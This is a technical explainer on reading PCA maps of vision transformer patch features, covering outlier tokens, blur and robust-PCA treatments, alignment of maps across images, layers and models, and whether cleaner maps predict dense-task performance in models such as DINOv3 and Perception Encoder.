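A cleaned map can also omit something the network relies on. According to *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025), large models with registers build their description of the whole image mainly from the registers. Attention maps over the patches therefore no longer accurately show how the model forms that description. A PCA map of the patch tokens also leaves out the registers.

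### The blur in *Perception Encoder*

Bolya and colleagues changed the PCA map rather than the network. They studied the largest version of Perception Encoder, a 50-layer model trained on images and videos paired with text. Up to layer 32, each token mainly attends to nearby tokens. From layer 33 on, every token attends to several background tokens, which the paper calls "global tokens".

The later layers still contain useful spatial information. Segmentation was best with features from layer 44, and depth estimation was best with features from layer 39. Tracking objects through a video by matching patches, without further training, was best at layer 32, where it scored 56.8, compared with 42.8 at the last layer.

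According to an appendix to the paper, plain PCA of such features "can be misleading". Each token has 1,536 channels, and only some of the information in them changes gradually from patch to patch. PCA doesn't distinguish this information from the rest, so the global tokens can take up much of its three dimensions and make the features look spatially poor even if they aren't.

To prevent this, Bolya and colleagues apply PCA to

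0.5x + 0.5g(x),

where x is the feature map and g is a Gaussian blur with a kernel size of 3 and σ = 1. The blur replaces each vector with a weighted average of the 3-by-3 block around it, and the other half of the formula retains some of the original detail. In one example, the background of the plain map was a jumble, while the map made with the blur showed the floor tiles. The network and its features were the same in both maps. Bolya and colleagues conclude that the information had been there all along and that PCA had failed to show it.

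This explanation is convincing for the tiles, because blurring features that contained no trace of the tiles would be very unlikely to produce a pattern that matches the photograph. But the evidence is only a few pictures, and the appendix doesn't measure how often the method helps.

The blur's weights determine the size of the effect. Each position keeps 0.60 of its own vector and receives about 0.06 of each neighbour beside, above or below it and 0.04 of each diagonal neighbour. An isolated outlier therefore keeps only 38 percent of its sum of squares, while a large uniform area keeps almost all of its own.

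In the 10-by-10 example, the blur reduces each outlier's contribution from 396 to 149 if the outliers are away from the object's outline and the edges of the grid. The object's contribution falls from 98 to about 87, because the contrast weakens along the outline. The first two components still show the outliers. If each outlier had norm 10, its contribution would fall from 99 to 37, and the first component would clearly show the object. This mild blur can therefore help against moderate outliers, but not against much larger ones. It also spreads the outliers, so that one of norm 20 adds a vector of length 1.2, longer than the neighbour's own, to each neighbour beside, above or below it.

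Blurring makes any smooth pattern more prominent, including gradients that arise only because neighbouring positions are similar. Applying the same formula around the ring of eight positions raises the share of the two broadest waves from 57 to 74 percent. Even if features at different positions are unrelated, the share of these waves rises from 29 to 48 percent. The blurred map can show broad patches of colour where the features are pure noise, so its smoothness isn't evidence that the original features were smooth.

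### What other treatments discard

Several other treatments limit the outliers more strongly than the blur does. The table gives the sums of squares for the 10-by-10 example.

| Treatment before PCA | Object contrast | Each outlier | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 396 | Nothing |
| Averaging with a blurred copy | 87 | 149 | Some fine detail |
| Clipping norms at 2 | 98 | 4 | Any length above the limit |
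| Scaling to unit length | 98 | 1 | All differences in length |
| Masking the outliers | 98 | 0 | The outlier tokens |

Norm clipping shortens only the vectors whose norm exceeds a chosen limit and preserves their directions. Masking excludes the outliers from the calculation, so the map has gaps unless the analyst fills them with a neutral colour. Both methods depend on the limit. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2, while Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP. For this reason, *SinkPruner* (2026), a method for reducing the number of image tokens a language model processes, ranks the tokens within each model instead of using a fixed limit.

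*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), a re-examination of Darcet and colleagues' findings, treats the top 2 percent of norms in each model as outliers. This threshold adapts to the model's scale, but it labels 2 percent of tokens as outliers even in a model that has none, so masking would remove ordinary patches. Chen and colleagues also found artefact tokens with low norms, which any upper limit on the norm would miss.

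Scaling vectors to unit length doesn't require choosing a limit, but it can fail if the ordinary tokens are very similar. Suppose object and background vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and two outliers share a direction perpendicular to both. After scaling, the object contrast contributes only 1.0 and the outliers contribute 3.9, so the outliers still determine component 1.

Spherical PCA, a robust variant, avoids this by subtracting a typical vector, such as a median, before scaling the vectors to unit length. In the same case, the object would contribute about 98 and the outliers about 2. But a patch that barely differs from the typical one then counts as much as a highly distinctive patch, so the method can magnify noise.

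Another kind of robust PCA splits the feature matrix X into two parts, L + S. L has to follow a small number of directions, while S collects large deviations. In the best-known version, S consists of scattered single numbers, which suits isolated faulty readings. For outlier tokens, it makes more sense to let S contain whole rows, because each row of X is one token. The method then looks for the split that minimises

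‖L‖\* + λ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ‖,

where ‖L‖\* is the sum of L's singular values, sᵢ is row i of S, and λ sets the cost of treating a token as an exception. The analyst then draws the map from L. A suitable λ would put the two outliers of the 10-by-10 example into S and leave the object in L. But a small, distinctive object that covers only two patches could also end up in S and vanish from the map. Masking by norm would keep it if its vectors had ordinary lengths.

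Siméoni and colleagues observed a different fault while training models with 7 billion parameters, one that the treatments for individual tokens aren't designed to fix. Registers had removed the outlier tokens, but a few channels reached very large values in all patches and images, and these values grew during training. Centring removes the constant part of such a channel, but the remaining variation could still dominate the components, even if it is small relative to the channel's original values. Unit-length scaling wouldn't help, because it shrinks all of a token's channels by the same factor. For the last layer, Siméoni and colleagues recommend the model's final normalisation. They also suggest batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its own spread and so brings the oversized channels into line with the rest.

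## When can two PCA maps be compared with each other?

Readers can compare two PCA maps colour by colour only if both use the same components, colour assignment and scaling. Fitting one PCA to both sets of activations can provide all three, but the activation vectors must have the same channels. Activations from the same layer of one network meet that condition for any two images, but activations from two separately trained networks do not.

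### What separate fits leave open

When an analyst fits PCA to each feature map separately, the sign of each component is arbitrary, so three components have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sign combinations. There are six ways to assign them to red, green and blue, which makes 48 possible pictures of the same scores. Two components with almost equal variance can also swap order.

With min–max scaling, the 48 pictures differ only by rotations and reflections of the RGB colour cube. The distance between any two positions' RGB values is the same in all of them, so none adds or removes a boundary. But they can look very different. On a standard screen, green contributes about 72 percent of the brightness of a white pixel and blue about 7 percent, so a speckled component is much easier to see in green than in blue.

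This matters for a well-known comparison in the DINOv3 report (Siméoni et al.), which shows maps for SigLIP 2, a version of Perception Encoder tuned for spatial tasks, DINOv2 with registers, and DINOv3. The report shows the pictures judged most compelling from all 48 combinations. It concludes from the figure that DINOv3's features are sharper, less noisy and more coherent in meaning.

The selection can't have created sharp outlines in DINOv3's score maps, but it could have affected how much noise a viewer notices, because a person chose the pictures by eye and knew which model was the team's own. The report gives no criterion for "compelling" and doesn't explain whether the team chose separately for each model. If the team did, one photograph has 48⁴, or about 5.3 million, possible rows of four maps. This doesn't show that the figure is unfair, and DINOv3 also did best when the team trained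 linear probes on the same four models' features, a test that doesn't use colours. But the selection makes the figure weaker evidence than four maps drawn by a fixed rule.

Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026) use such a rule for the signs in *LocaLeJEPA*, a paper on training vision networks without labels. They find the channel with the largest absolute weight in each component and make that weight positive, so anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same picture. The rule is fragile when a component's two largest weights are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign. If they change from 0.52 and −0.51 to 0.51 and −0.52, the direction hardly moves, but the rule reverses its sign and inverts one of the three colours.

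### When a component is stable

Whether a component keeps its direction after a small change in the features depends on the gap between its variance and those of its neighbours. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the channels, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on from largest to smallest. Let Σ + E be the matrix after the change, and θ the angle between the old and new directions of component k. A common form of the Davis–Kahan theorem states that

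sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / min(λₖ₋₁ − λₖ, λₖ − λₖ₊₁),

where ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector. For component 1, only the gap to component 2 counts.

Suppose the first four eigenvalues are 10, 5, 4.8 and 1, and ‖E‖ is 0.1. Component 1 has a gap of 5, so sin θ is at most 0.04 and the component turns by no more than 2.3 degrees. The eigenvalues of components 2 and 3 are only 0.2 apart, so the bound for each is 1, which allows any angle.

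The bound describes the worst case, but large turns do happen. If the change adds a covariance of 0.1 between components 2 and 3, both turn by 22.5 degrees. The same covariance between components 1 and 2 would turn those two by only 1.1 degrees. If the change instead lowers the variance along component 2 by 0.11 and raises it along component 3 by the same amount, the two swap places. Shields and colleagues found swaps of this kind between climate patterns with nearly equal variance.

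In this example, the plane containing components 2 and 3 barely moves, because the nearest other eigenvalue is 3.8 away. Distances between positions, measured with all three scores, therefore stay almost the same while two of the colours mix or swap. The gap between the third and fourth eigenvalues matters more, because the map doesn't show the fourth component. If λ₄ were 4.7 instead of 1, a small change could replace one pattern in the map with another.

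### Different maps, same information, and the reverse

Rotating all of a layer's channels together doesn't change its PCA maps, apart from their arbitrary signs, because rotation preserves the inner products between positions. In the 2-by-2 example, rotating the two active channels by 45 degrees changes position a from (3, 1) to (1.41, 2.83), but its scores are still 3 and 1.

Stretching a channel, however, can change the map. If we multiply channel 2 of that example by 4, the four centred vectors become (3, 4), (3, −4), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). Channel 2 now accounts for 64 percent of the variance instead of 10 percent, so it becomes component 1. Position b changes from red to green, and position c from green to red. A viewer might conclude that the two layers represent the image differently.

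A linear readout can recover the same information from both versions, because it only has to divide its weight for channel 2 by 4. The next layer of a network can do the same, so two networks with identical outputs can have different PCA maps. But the distances between the vectors have changed. Position a was closest to b, at a distance of 2, but b is now 8 away and c is still 6 away, so a method that looks for the most similar patch would give a different answer. The new map reflects this change in distances, and it would be a mistake to interpret it as a change in information.

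The opposite error needs at least four components. Take a grid with two rows and four columns, and let two models represent it with patterns of plus and minus values:

| Component | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left half against right half, ±6 | Same |
| 2 | Top against bottom, ±4 | Same |
| 3 | Odd against even columns, ±3 | Same |
| 4 | Two diagonally opposite quarters against the other two, ±2 | Checkerboard, ±2 |

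The two PCA maps are identical, and each captures 94 percent of its model's variance. Yet a linear readout could recover the diagonal quarters from model A, while no weighted sum of model B's channels would correlate with them. The 6 percent that the maps leave out could well matter, since in the small networks of Lampinen and colleagues, a property that accounted for about 5 percent of the variance determined one of the two answers.

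### Two images in one layer

To compare two images at the same layer, an analyst can fit one PCA to the patch activations of both, as in the DINOv2 recipe. If both maps also use the same colour scaling, patches with equal scores have the same colour in both.

Even then, the colours describe differences within the chosen set of images. If two images have equally large grids and their average vectors are a distance D apart, that difference adds a variance of D²/4. Suppose D is 7, which adds 12.25, and the largest variance along any direction within the images is 10. If the difference between the averages is perpendicular to the other variation, component 1 separates one image from the other. This could happen with a photograph and a drawing of the same dog. Subtracting each image's own mean prevents it, but can create a false difference. Grass in a picture of only grass would then score about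 zero, while the same grass beside a dog would not.

Image size also matters. An image with four times as many patches contributes four times as many rows, so it influences the components more unless the analyst weights the rows or samples the same number from each image.

*Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* uses a joint fit to compare predicted features with real ones. Its model predicts how the features of a fixed image network will change from one video frame to the next. The real and predicted vectors have the same channels, so the paper pools them across all the frames being compared and fits PCA once. It then scales each component with the 1st and 99th percentiles of the pooled scores. Both pictures share the same components and scaling, so a predicted patch that is more orange than the real one has different scores. The paper computes new components for each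 video example, so colours aren't comparable between examples.

The paper also shows the size of the prediction errors, measured as distances between predicted and real features after projection. Projection can shorten these distances but not lengthen them, so the measured errors may be smaller than the true ones.

Climate scientists call the joint fit "common EOFs", after the empirical orthogonal functions they use. In *Various ways of using empirical orthogonal functions for climate model evaluation*, Benestad, Mezghani and colleagues (2023) compare many climate models by extracting the main patterns from a joint dataset. The method is simple but not widely used. A RealClimate blog post by one of the same researchers, *The established ground and new ideas* (rasmus, 2023), reports a single mention of it in 2,409 pages of an assessment by the UN's climate panel.

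A joint fit suits climate models because their variables, such as air pressure over Iceland, mean the same thing in every model. Neural network channels have no such shared meaning, so channel 300 in one network does not correspond to channel 300 in another.

### Two checkpoints of one model

Two checkpoints from one training run fall between these cases. Channel 300 is the same unit in both, so a joint fit is possible, but training may have changed which direction represents a given property.

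Suppose an object differs from its background equally strongly at two checkpoints, but the direction of the difference has turned by 30 degrees. If PCA is fitted to both checkpoints together, component 1 lies halfway between the two directions and accounts for 93 percent of the variance. Component 2 accounts for the other 7 percent, with opposite signs at the two checkpoints. If red shows component 1, green shows component 2 and each is stretched to its full range, the first checkpoint shows a yellow object on black and the second a red object on green. Fitting each checkpoint separately would give the same map twice, up to sign.

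Both results are correct. The joint fit shows that the direction has moved, although scaling each component on its own exaggerates the movement. With one scale for both components, the object would be orange in the first map and a redder orange in the second. The separate fits show that the spatial pattern is the same.

To follow separately fitted components through training, an analyst has to keep their signs consistent. Motta, Wu and Pourahmadi (2023), in *√2-estimation for smooth eigenvectors of matrix-valued functions*, do this for covariance matrices that change over time by comparing each component with its predecessor and reversing it if the two are more than √2 apart. The usual convention of making a component's first entry positive fails for a series of matrices, because the component suddenly flips when that entry passes through zero.

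The threshold comes from a simple identity. For two vectors x and y of length one,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2xᵀy,

so the distance exceeds √2 exactly when the inner product is negative, which means that the angle is more than 90 degrees. With an inner product of −0.9, for example, the two vectors are 1.95 apart. Reversing one of them reduces the distance to 0.45.

When two eigenvalues cross, their components swap order, so Motta and colleagues match the components to the right curves before correcting the signs. Doing the same across checkpoints would keep a pattern in the same colour even if it drops from second to third place. The rule depends on small steps between checkpoints. In a space with 768 channels, the inner product of two unrelated directions is typically within a few hundredths of zero. If two checkpoints are so far apart that their components are nearly perpendicular, the sign of the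 inner product is close to random.

A third option is to compute the components at one reference checkpoint and project the activations from all the others onto them. *Quantifying the agreement between observed and simulated extratropical modes of interannual variability* (2022) does this for climate models and calls it the common basis function approach. It projects each model's departures from average onto patterns computed from observations, so there are no separate components to match. Observations are a natural reference for climate models, but a training run has no equivalent. If the reference is the last checkpoint, early maps may look empty because they don't show the directions in which the early activations vary most. If the reference is an early checkpoint, later maps can't show directions that became important only afterwards.

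### Two layers of one network

Layers of a convolutional network often have different numbers of channels, and even when the numbers match, each layer computes its channels with its own filters. Fitting one PCA to several such layers therefore has no clear meaning.

Most vision transformers are different, because each step adds its output to the token it receives. If x is a token before layer l and f is everything that the layer adds, the token afterwards is

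xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ).

This running sum is called the residual stream. Channel 300 after layer 6 is channel 300 after layer 5 plus an update, so the layers share coordinates. If later layers add nothing along a direction, a patch's score along it stays the same, and a PCA fitted to the layers together can show this as an unchanged colour.

Even with shared coordinates, a colour may not mean the same thing in both layers. A layer can subtract an object signal along one direction and add it back along another. The joint map would then change colour between the layers, while two separate maps would stay the same, as with checkpoints. Each layer also reads the stream through its own weights, so two layers may use the same direction for different purposes. A joint fit can therefore show whether information stays in the same direction, but not whether two layers contain the same information.

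Differences in scale between the layers also affect the result. If the features of layer 12 spread three times as widely as those of layer 4, they have nine times the variance and account for 90 percent of the variation within the two layers. The components then mostly describe layer 12, and layer 4 may look almost uniform. If the layers' average vectors differ, component 1 may only separate one layer from the other. Centring each layer and dividing it by its overall spread removes both effects, but also hides how much the features grow with depth.

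An analyst can check whether the joint components suit a layer by dividing the variance they capture in that layer by the variance its own first three components capture. A ratio near 1 means the joint map shows about as much of the layer's variance as a map fitted to that layer alone, while a ratio near 0 means it omits most of what the separate map would show.

The argument applies only to vectors in the residual stream. Keys, queries and values come from separate learned matrices in each layer, so their channels don't correspond across layers. The final normalisation rescales each token's vector and then each channel, so its output isn't directly comparable with earlier layers.

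### Two separately trained models

Networks with the same design and training data may not develop matching channels. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a convolutional network on ImageNet from different random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 percent. The researchers then measured the correlation between each channel in one network and each channel in another over the validation images.

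In the first layer, which has 96 channels, the best-matched channels had correlations near 1 with their partners in the other network, while the worst-matched had correlations of only about 0.3. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen if one network uses six filters to cover the same range of faces that another covers with five, because a one-to-one matching would leave one filter without a proper partner. They conclude that networks share some low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular directions that span them. Reordering the channels is therefore not enough to align two networks.

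The 2-by-2 example shows what happens if an analyst ignores this. Let model B be a copy of model A with channels 1 and 2 swapped. Separate fits give identical maps, which is correct. In a joint fit, both channels have the same pooled variance and no correlation, so the data don't determine the components. If the software returns the channels themselves as the components, position b scores (3, −1) in model A and (−1, 3) in model B, so it gets different colours even though the models are equivalent.

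Tandon and colleagues therefore fit PCA separately for each model, but jointly over images. They compare their training method with LeJEPA, an earlier method, on three kinds of network. For each combination of method and network, they pool the features of five photographs of golden retrievers and compute one set of components. They state that colours can be compared between photographs within a model but not between models, and that the maps aren't a quantitative test of how well a model locates objects.

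This practice and the single joint fit in *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* would each be wrong for the other's data. The video paper compares real and predicted vectors in one feature space, whereas Tandon and colleagues compare networks that learned their channels independently.

The colours in the retriever maps aren't comparable, so readers can only compare the spatial patterns. Tandon and colleagues report that objects stand out from the background with both training methods. But on the ordinary transformer, a linear classifier for ImageNet was right 62.1 percent of the time with their method and at most 51.6 percent with LeJEPA. The classifier used one vector per image, so these results don't contradict the maps, but they do show that models aren't necessarily equally good just because the object is visible in both maps.

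One of the three networks places its final output in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which distances grow quickly towards the edge. Its PCA map uses the ordinary vectors from just before that step, so it doesn't show how the step arranges them. This calls for care in reading the caption, which presents the maps as showing similar structure across very different geometries.

### Aligning two models

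An analyst has to align two models' channels before their colours can be compared. Both models need to process the same images on the same grid. For their figure, Siméoni and colleagues used images of 1,280 by 960 pixels for models with 16-pixel patches and 1,120 by 840 pixels for models with 14-pixel patches, which gives a grid of 80 by 60 positions in each case.

Let A and B be the two centred feature matrices, with matching positions in matching rows. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

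‖A − BQ‖².

The solution is Q = PRᵀ, where PDRᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BᵀA. If one model has fewer channels, the analyst fills the missing columns with zeros. The analyst can then apply the components of A to BQ as well, and use the same colours and scaling for both maps.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can correct for more than a rotation between two models. It finds a weighted sum of A's channels and a weighted sum of B's that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It can undo the stretching of a channel, so it treats two models as equivalent whenever a linear readout could recover the same information from both. But it ignores variance, so a faint pattern counts as much as a dominant one, and a map coloured using CCA is no longer a PCA map.

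An analyst can also avoid aligning channels by comparing the two Gram matrices, which contain only the inner products between positions. The 2-by-2 example shows how the methods differ:

| Change in the second model | Separate PCA maps | Procrustes | CCA | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels rotated | Same, up to sign | Exact match | Exact match | Same |
| Channel 2 multiplied by 4 | Two positions swap colours | Each vector still 3 away from its partner | Exact match | Inner product of a and b changes from 8 to −7 |

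Alignment can also make models look more similar than they are. With 196 patches from one photograph and 768 channels per model, CCA will usually give perfect correlations even between unrelated features, because there are more channels than positions. Procrustes is more restricted, but it can still rotate a gradient in one model onto a gradient in the other, even when both come only from spatial smoothness. Computing the alignment on many images and drawing the maps for different images reduces this risk.

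The Gram matrix avoids this problem because it needs no fitted alignment, although smoothness can still make two Gram matrices similar. The matrix is too large to show as one map, but each row can be laid out on the image grid to show how similar one chosen patch is to all the others. Once every vector is scaled to unit length, the values are cosine similarities between −1 and 1. Siméoni and colleagues use such maps elsewhere in their report, marking the chosen patch with a red cross. Maps that use the same patch and colour scale for every model have no arbitrary signs, order or colour assignment, but each shows similarities to only one patch.

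## Does a cleaner-looking PCA map mean a better representation?

A cleaner-looking PCA map does not reliably mean a better representation. Models with cleaner maps often do better on dense tasks, such as segmentation and depth estimation, which need an answer for every part of an image. But a PCA map leaves out properties of the features that matter for some uses, and a model with a bland map can outscore one with a well-organised map. A clean map is also a poor predictor of how well a model classifies whole images.

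The idea that cleaner maps mean better features is usually implicit. For example, Siméoni and colleagues praise the look of DINOv3's maps, then write that its segmentation and depth scores "reflect the visual results".

There is a good argument that a cleaner map means a better representation. If a dog and its background have clearly different scores, their feature vectors must differ at least as much, so a linear probe could use that difference to find the dog. Methods that compare patches directly would benefit too, because high-variance directions have the most influence on distances between patches, and visible noise affects those same distances. Results from DINOv2 fit this argument, since removing its outlier tokens helped object discovery far more than segmentation with a trained layer.

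However, a clean map shows only that a few contrasts are strong. A network that gave every object patch one fixed vector and every background patch another would produce a perfectly clean map, but no classifier could use its features to tell a dog from a cat. A messy map can also hide useful information, such as the floor tiles that appeared only after blurring in Perception Encoder's maps.

### Gram anchoring in DINOv3

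During long training of DINOv3's largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, the image classification accuracy of a linear layer on the class token kept rising. But segmentation with a linear layer on the patch tokens got worse after about 200,000 training steps and eventually fell below its early level.

To find the cause, Siméoni and colleagues mapped the similarity between one patch and all the others. At 200,000 steps, the maps were smooth and the high similarities well localised. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had become highly similar to the chosen one. The patch tokens were becoming more similar to the class token and losing some of their local character. Outlier tokens weren't responsible, because registers had kept the norms stable.

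The remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a loss that pulls the similarities between patches back towards those of an earlier checkpoint, called the Gram teacher. Let X_S and X_G hold the patch features of the current network and the Gram teacher, with one row per patch and every row scaled to length one. The loss is

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two tables of cosine similarities. If a dog patch and a grass patch have a similarity of 0.2 in the teacher and 0.6 in the current network, they contribute 0.4² twice, or 0.32, because each pair appears twice in the table. The features themselves can still change, as long as the similarities stay close to the teacher's.

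The team added this loss only after a million steps, and performance on dense tasks improved within the next 10,000. In a second version, the teacher processes images at twice the usual resolution, and the team smooths its feature maps by shrinking them to the normal size. The table shows the results, with segmentation scores from 0 to 100 measuring the overlap between predicted and true regions.

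| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation, ADE20k | Depth error, NYU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000, normal resolution | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

A teacher from step 1,000,000 gave worse results, because its own patch similarities had already deteriorated.

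With the best teacher, segmentation improved by 5.4 points and the depth error fell by about 8 percent, while classification barely changed. The similarity maps also became much cleaner. This is better evidence for a link between the maps' appearance and performance on dense tasks than a comparison of unrelated models, because the network and most of its training were the same.

Gram anchoring acts directly on what PCA maps show. It trains the student to match the teacher's Gram matrix, and a PCA map depends only on that matrix after centring. If the loss reached zero, the student's unit-length features would give the same PCA map as the teacher's, apart from arbitrary signs. A clean map after Gram anchoring therefore confirms that the training achieved its immediate aim, but the evidence that this aim was useful comes from the segmentation and depth scores.

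### Four maps beside their scores

Siméoni and colleagues visually compared SigLIP 2, PE-spatial (the spatially tuned Perception Encoder), DINOv2 with registers and DINOv3. They ranked DINOv3 first but didn't rank the other three.

The table compares the same models on dense tasks. The segmentation and depth tests use a linear layer trained on the frozen features, while the other tests compare patch features directly.

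| Test | SigLIP 2 | PE-spatial | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 42.7 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 55.9 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Depth error, KITTI (lower is better) | 3.273 | 3.082 | 2.624 | 2.346 |
| Matching points on the same object, NAVI | 49.4 | 53.8 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| Matching points on different objects of one class, SPair | 42.6 | 49.6 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
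| Object discovery, VOC 2007 | 20.5 | 51.2 | 55.6 | 66.1 |
| Video tracking, DAVIS, low resolution | 56.1 | 68.4 | 63.9 | 71.1 |
| Video tracking, DAVIS, high resolution | 62.9 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 83.3 |

DINOv3 is the best of the four in both the visual ranking and the scores. SigLIP 2 comes last in every row. PE-spatial beats DINOv2 on NYUv2 depth and low-resolution tracking but loses to it on the other tests, so no single ranking of the maps by cleanliness could match all the scores.

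The agreement on DINOv3 is also weaker evidence than it might seem from eight rows. Someone choosing at random would pick the best of four models a quarter of the time, and the rows aren't independent, because a strong model tends to do well on several tests. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for DINOv2. Its size and training could explain both the cleaner map and the higher scores.

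A harder test would have included AM-RADIO, a model trained to reproduce the features of several others. Its ADE20k score of 53.0 was the closest to DINOv3's in the table, but the figure doesn't show its map. The maps also have 80 by 60 positions, while the segmentation tests used 1,024 patch tokens per image, so the maps and the scores are based on features at different resolutions.

The models rank differently on whole-image classification. A linear classifier on ImageNet was 89.1 percent accurate with SigLIP 2 and 88.4 percent accurate with DINOv3.

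Even among dense tasks, which model does better can depend on the task. Web-DINO, a large model trained with a version of DINOv2's method, beat SigLIP 2 by 5.6 points at matching locations on the same object, but lost by 10.4 points when the locations were on different objects of the same class. If Web-DINO's map had looked better than SigLIP 2's, that would have correctly predicted only the first result.

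The best layer also varies with the task. Bolya and colleagues connected a language model to three layers of Perception Encoder and averaged its scores on tasks such as captioning and answering questions about images. Layer 47 scored 78.1, layer 41 scored 76.9, and layer 50, the last layer, scored 75.9. Video tracking worked best at layer 32. The layer with the cleanest map therefore can't be the best for both uses.

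Visible noise does seem to matter for object discovery. With the TokenCut method, the original DINO's base model located an object correctly in 60.1 percent of the VOC 2007 images, compared with 55.6 percent for DINOv2. Siméoni and colleagues attribute this partly to the artefacts visible in DINOv2's PCA map. They adjusted TokenCut's similarity threshold for each model, so a shared threshold that suited DINO better can't explain the gap.

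### Measuring spatial structure without a picture

*What matters for Representation Alignment* (Singh, Leng and colleagues, 2025) measures how patch features are organised and tests whether this predicts how useful they are for training image generators. In representation alignment, a generator trains faster by learning to match its intermediate features to those of an already trained vision model, called the encoder.

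The researchers tested 27 encoders and judged the resulting generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. They then correlated FID with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and with four measures of spatial structure. The table gives the absolute correlation for the largest generator, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

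| Measure of the encoder | What it measures | Correlation with FID |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | How well patch tokens identify the image's class | 0.260 |
| Correlation decay slope (CDS) | How steeply similarity falls with distance | 0.847 |
| Local versus distant similarity (LDS) | Average similarity of nearby patches minus that of distant ones | 0.852 |
| Semantic-region self-similarity (SRSS) | Similarity of nearby patches on one object minus similarity to distant patches outside it | 0.885 |
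| Root-mean-square contrast (RMSC) | Typical distance of unit-length patch vectors from their average | 0.888 |

Based on the squared correlations, probe accuracy accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in FID between encoders, while the spatial measures account for 72 to 79 percent. The pattern held for two smaller generators and for a different measure of image quality. But several of the 27 encoders are different sizes of the same model, so they aren't all independent cases.

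For example, PE-Core-G, the largest standard Perception Encoder, had a probe accuracy of 82.8 percent and gave an FID of 32.3. The much smaller PE-Spatial-B had a probe accuracy of only 53.1 percent but gave a better (lower) FID of roughly 21.

These results support the view that relationships between patches can matter more than image-level accuracy. They don't show that people can judge those relationships from a PCA map. All four spatial measures use the full feature vectors, and the one with the highest correlation measures something that a PCA map with the usual colour scaling can't show. For T patch vectors x̂ₜ of length one, with average x̄,

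RMSC² = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂ₜ − x̄‖² = 1 − ‖x̄‖².

This is the total variance of the unit-length features. The term ‖x̄‖² is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of patches, including each patch with itself. RMSC is 0.32 if this average is 0.9 and 0.71 if it is 0.5. Two sets of features with these different RMSC values could still give identical maps after min–max scaling.

RMSC also doesn't use the patches' positions, so shuffling the patches would leave it unchanged. The correlations therefore can't show whether the generator benefits from the spatial arrangement of the features or just from larger differences between patches.

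LDS and CDS do use positions, but smoothness alone can raise them. In the ring of eight positions, similarity halves with every step. If "nearby" means fewer than four steps apart, nearby pairs have an average similarity of 0.29 and opposite pairs 0.06. LDS is the difference, 0.23, even though the ring has no distinct regions. SRSS uses outlines of real objects, but smooth features can raise it too, because it compares nearby patches inside an object with distant patches outside it.

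### A change that a PCA map can't show

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues added a multiple of the class token to every patch token in DINOv2:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + αc,

where xᵢ is the patch token, c is the class token of the same image, and α sets the strength. As they raised α from 0 to 0.5, probe accuracy rose from 70.7 to 78.5 percent, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4.

A PCA map of one image would stay exactly the same throughout, because centring removes any vector that all patches share.

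The features became better for classification and worse for training a generator, and neither change would appear in the map. Cosine similarity between patches does change. For example, adding the same vector of length 2 to two patch vectors of length 1, with all three perpendicular to each other, raises the patches' similarity from 0 to 0.8 but leaves the distance between them the same. A map could show a difference if PCA were fit jointly to several images, because each image has its own class token, or if the tokens were scaled to unit length before PCA.

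The DINOv3 patch tokens also became more similar to the class token during training. If the change had only added the same vector to every patch, an ordinary PCA map would not have shown it. The similarity maps suggest that the change varied across patches, because some unrelated patches became much more similar to the chosen patch than others did.

Singh and colleagues then tried to increase the contrast between patches. They subtracted 60 to 80 percent of the average patch vector and divided each channel by its standard deviation over the image. They also replaced the small network that connects the generator to the encoder's features with a convolution, which combines information from neighbouring positions.

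With PE-Core-G, the two changes together reduced FID after 100,000 training steps from 32.35 to 18.19, and the first change alone reduced it to 21.72. With DINOv2, both changes together reduced it less, from 19.06 to 16.96. These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the features and saw the generator improve. But subtracting part of the average would again leave the PCA map unchanged, and only dividing the channels could alter it.

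The paper also gives an example of sharper maps coming from less useful features. The segmentation model SAM2 derives object outlines from raw scores called mask logits. Citing Bolya and colleagues, the paper notes that these logits give sharper spatial maps than SAM2's intermediate features but are unsuitable as targets for the generator, so the researchers used the intermediate features.

### Separable organs in CT scans

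*Jolia* presents a model that learns from CT scans and radiology reports. The model learns to match each scan with its whole report, and parts of the scan with report sections on particular organs or body regions. This training doesn't require anyone to mark the organs in the scans.

An appendix shows PCA maps of one scan for several models, with the first component left out. Jolia's developers call its maps the "most anatomically coherent" and describe the heart, bones and liver as clearly separable. They find the maps from models trained only on whole reports coarser, and see little spatial differentiation in the map from Merlin, an earlier model for abdominal scans.

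In this scan, the heart, bones and liver have different scores on the displayed components, so their features differ. The model could produce these differences without recognising organs. Bone is much brighter than soft tissue on a CT scan, and the heart and liver lie in different places, so brightness and position could account for much of the colour difference. To show that organs are separable in general, researchers would need to train a linear probe to label the organ at each position in some patients' scans, then test it on other patients' scans.

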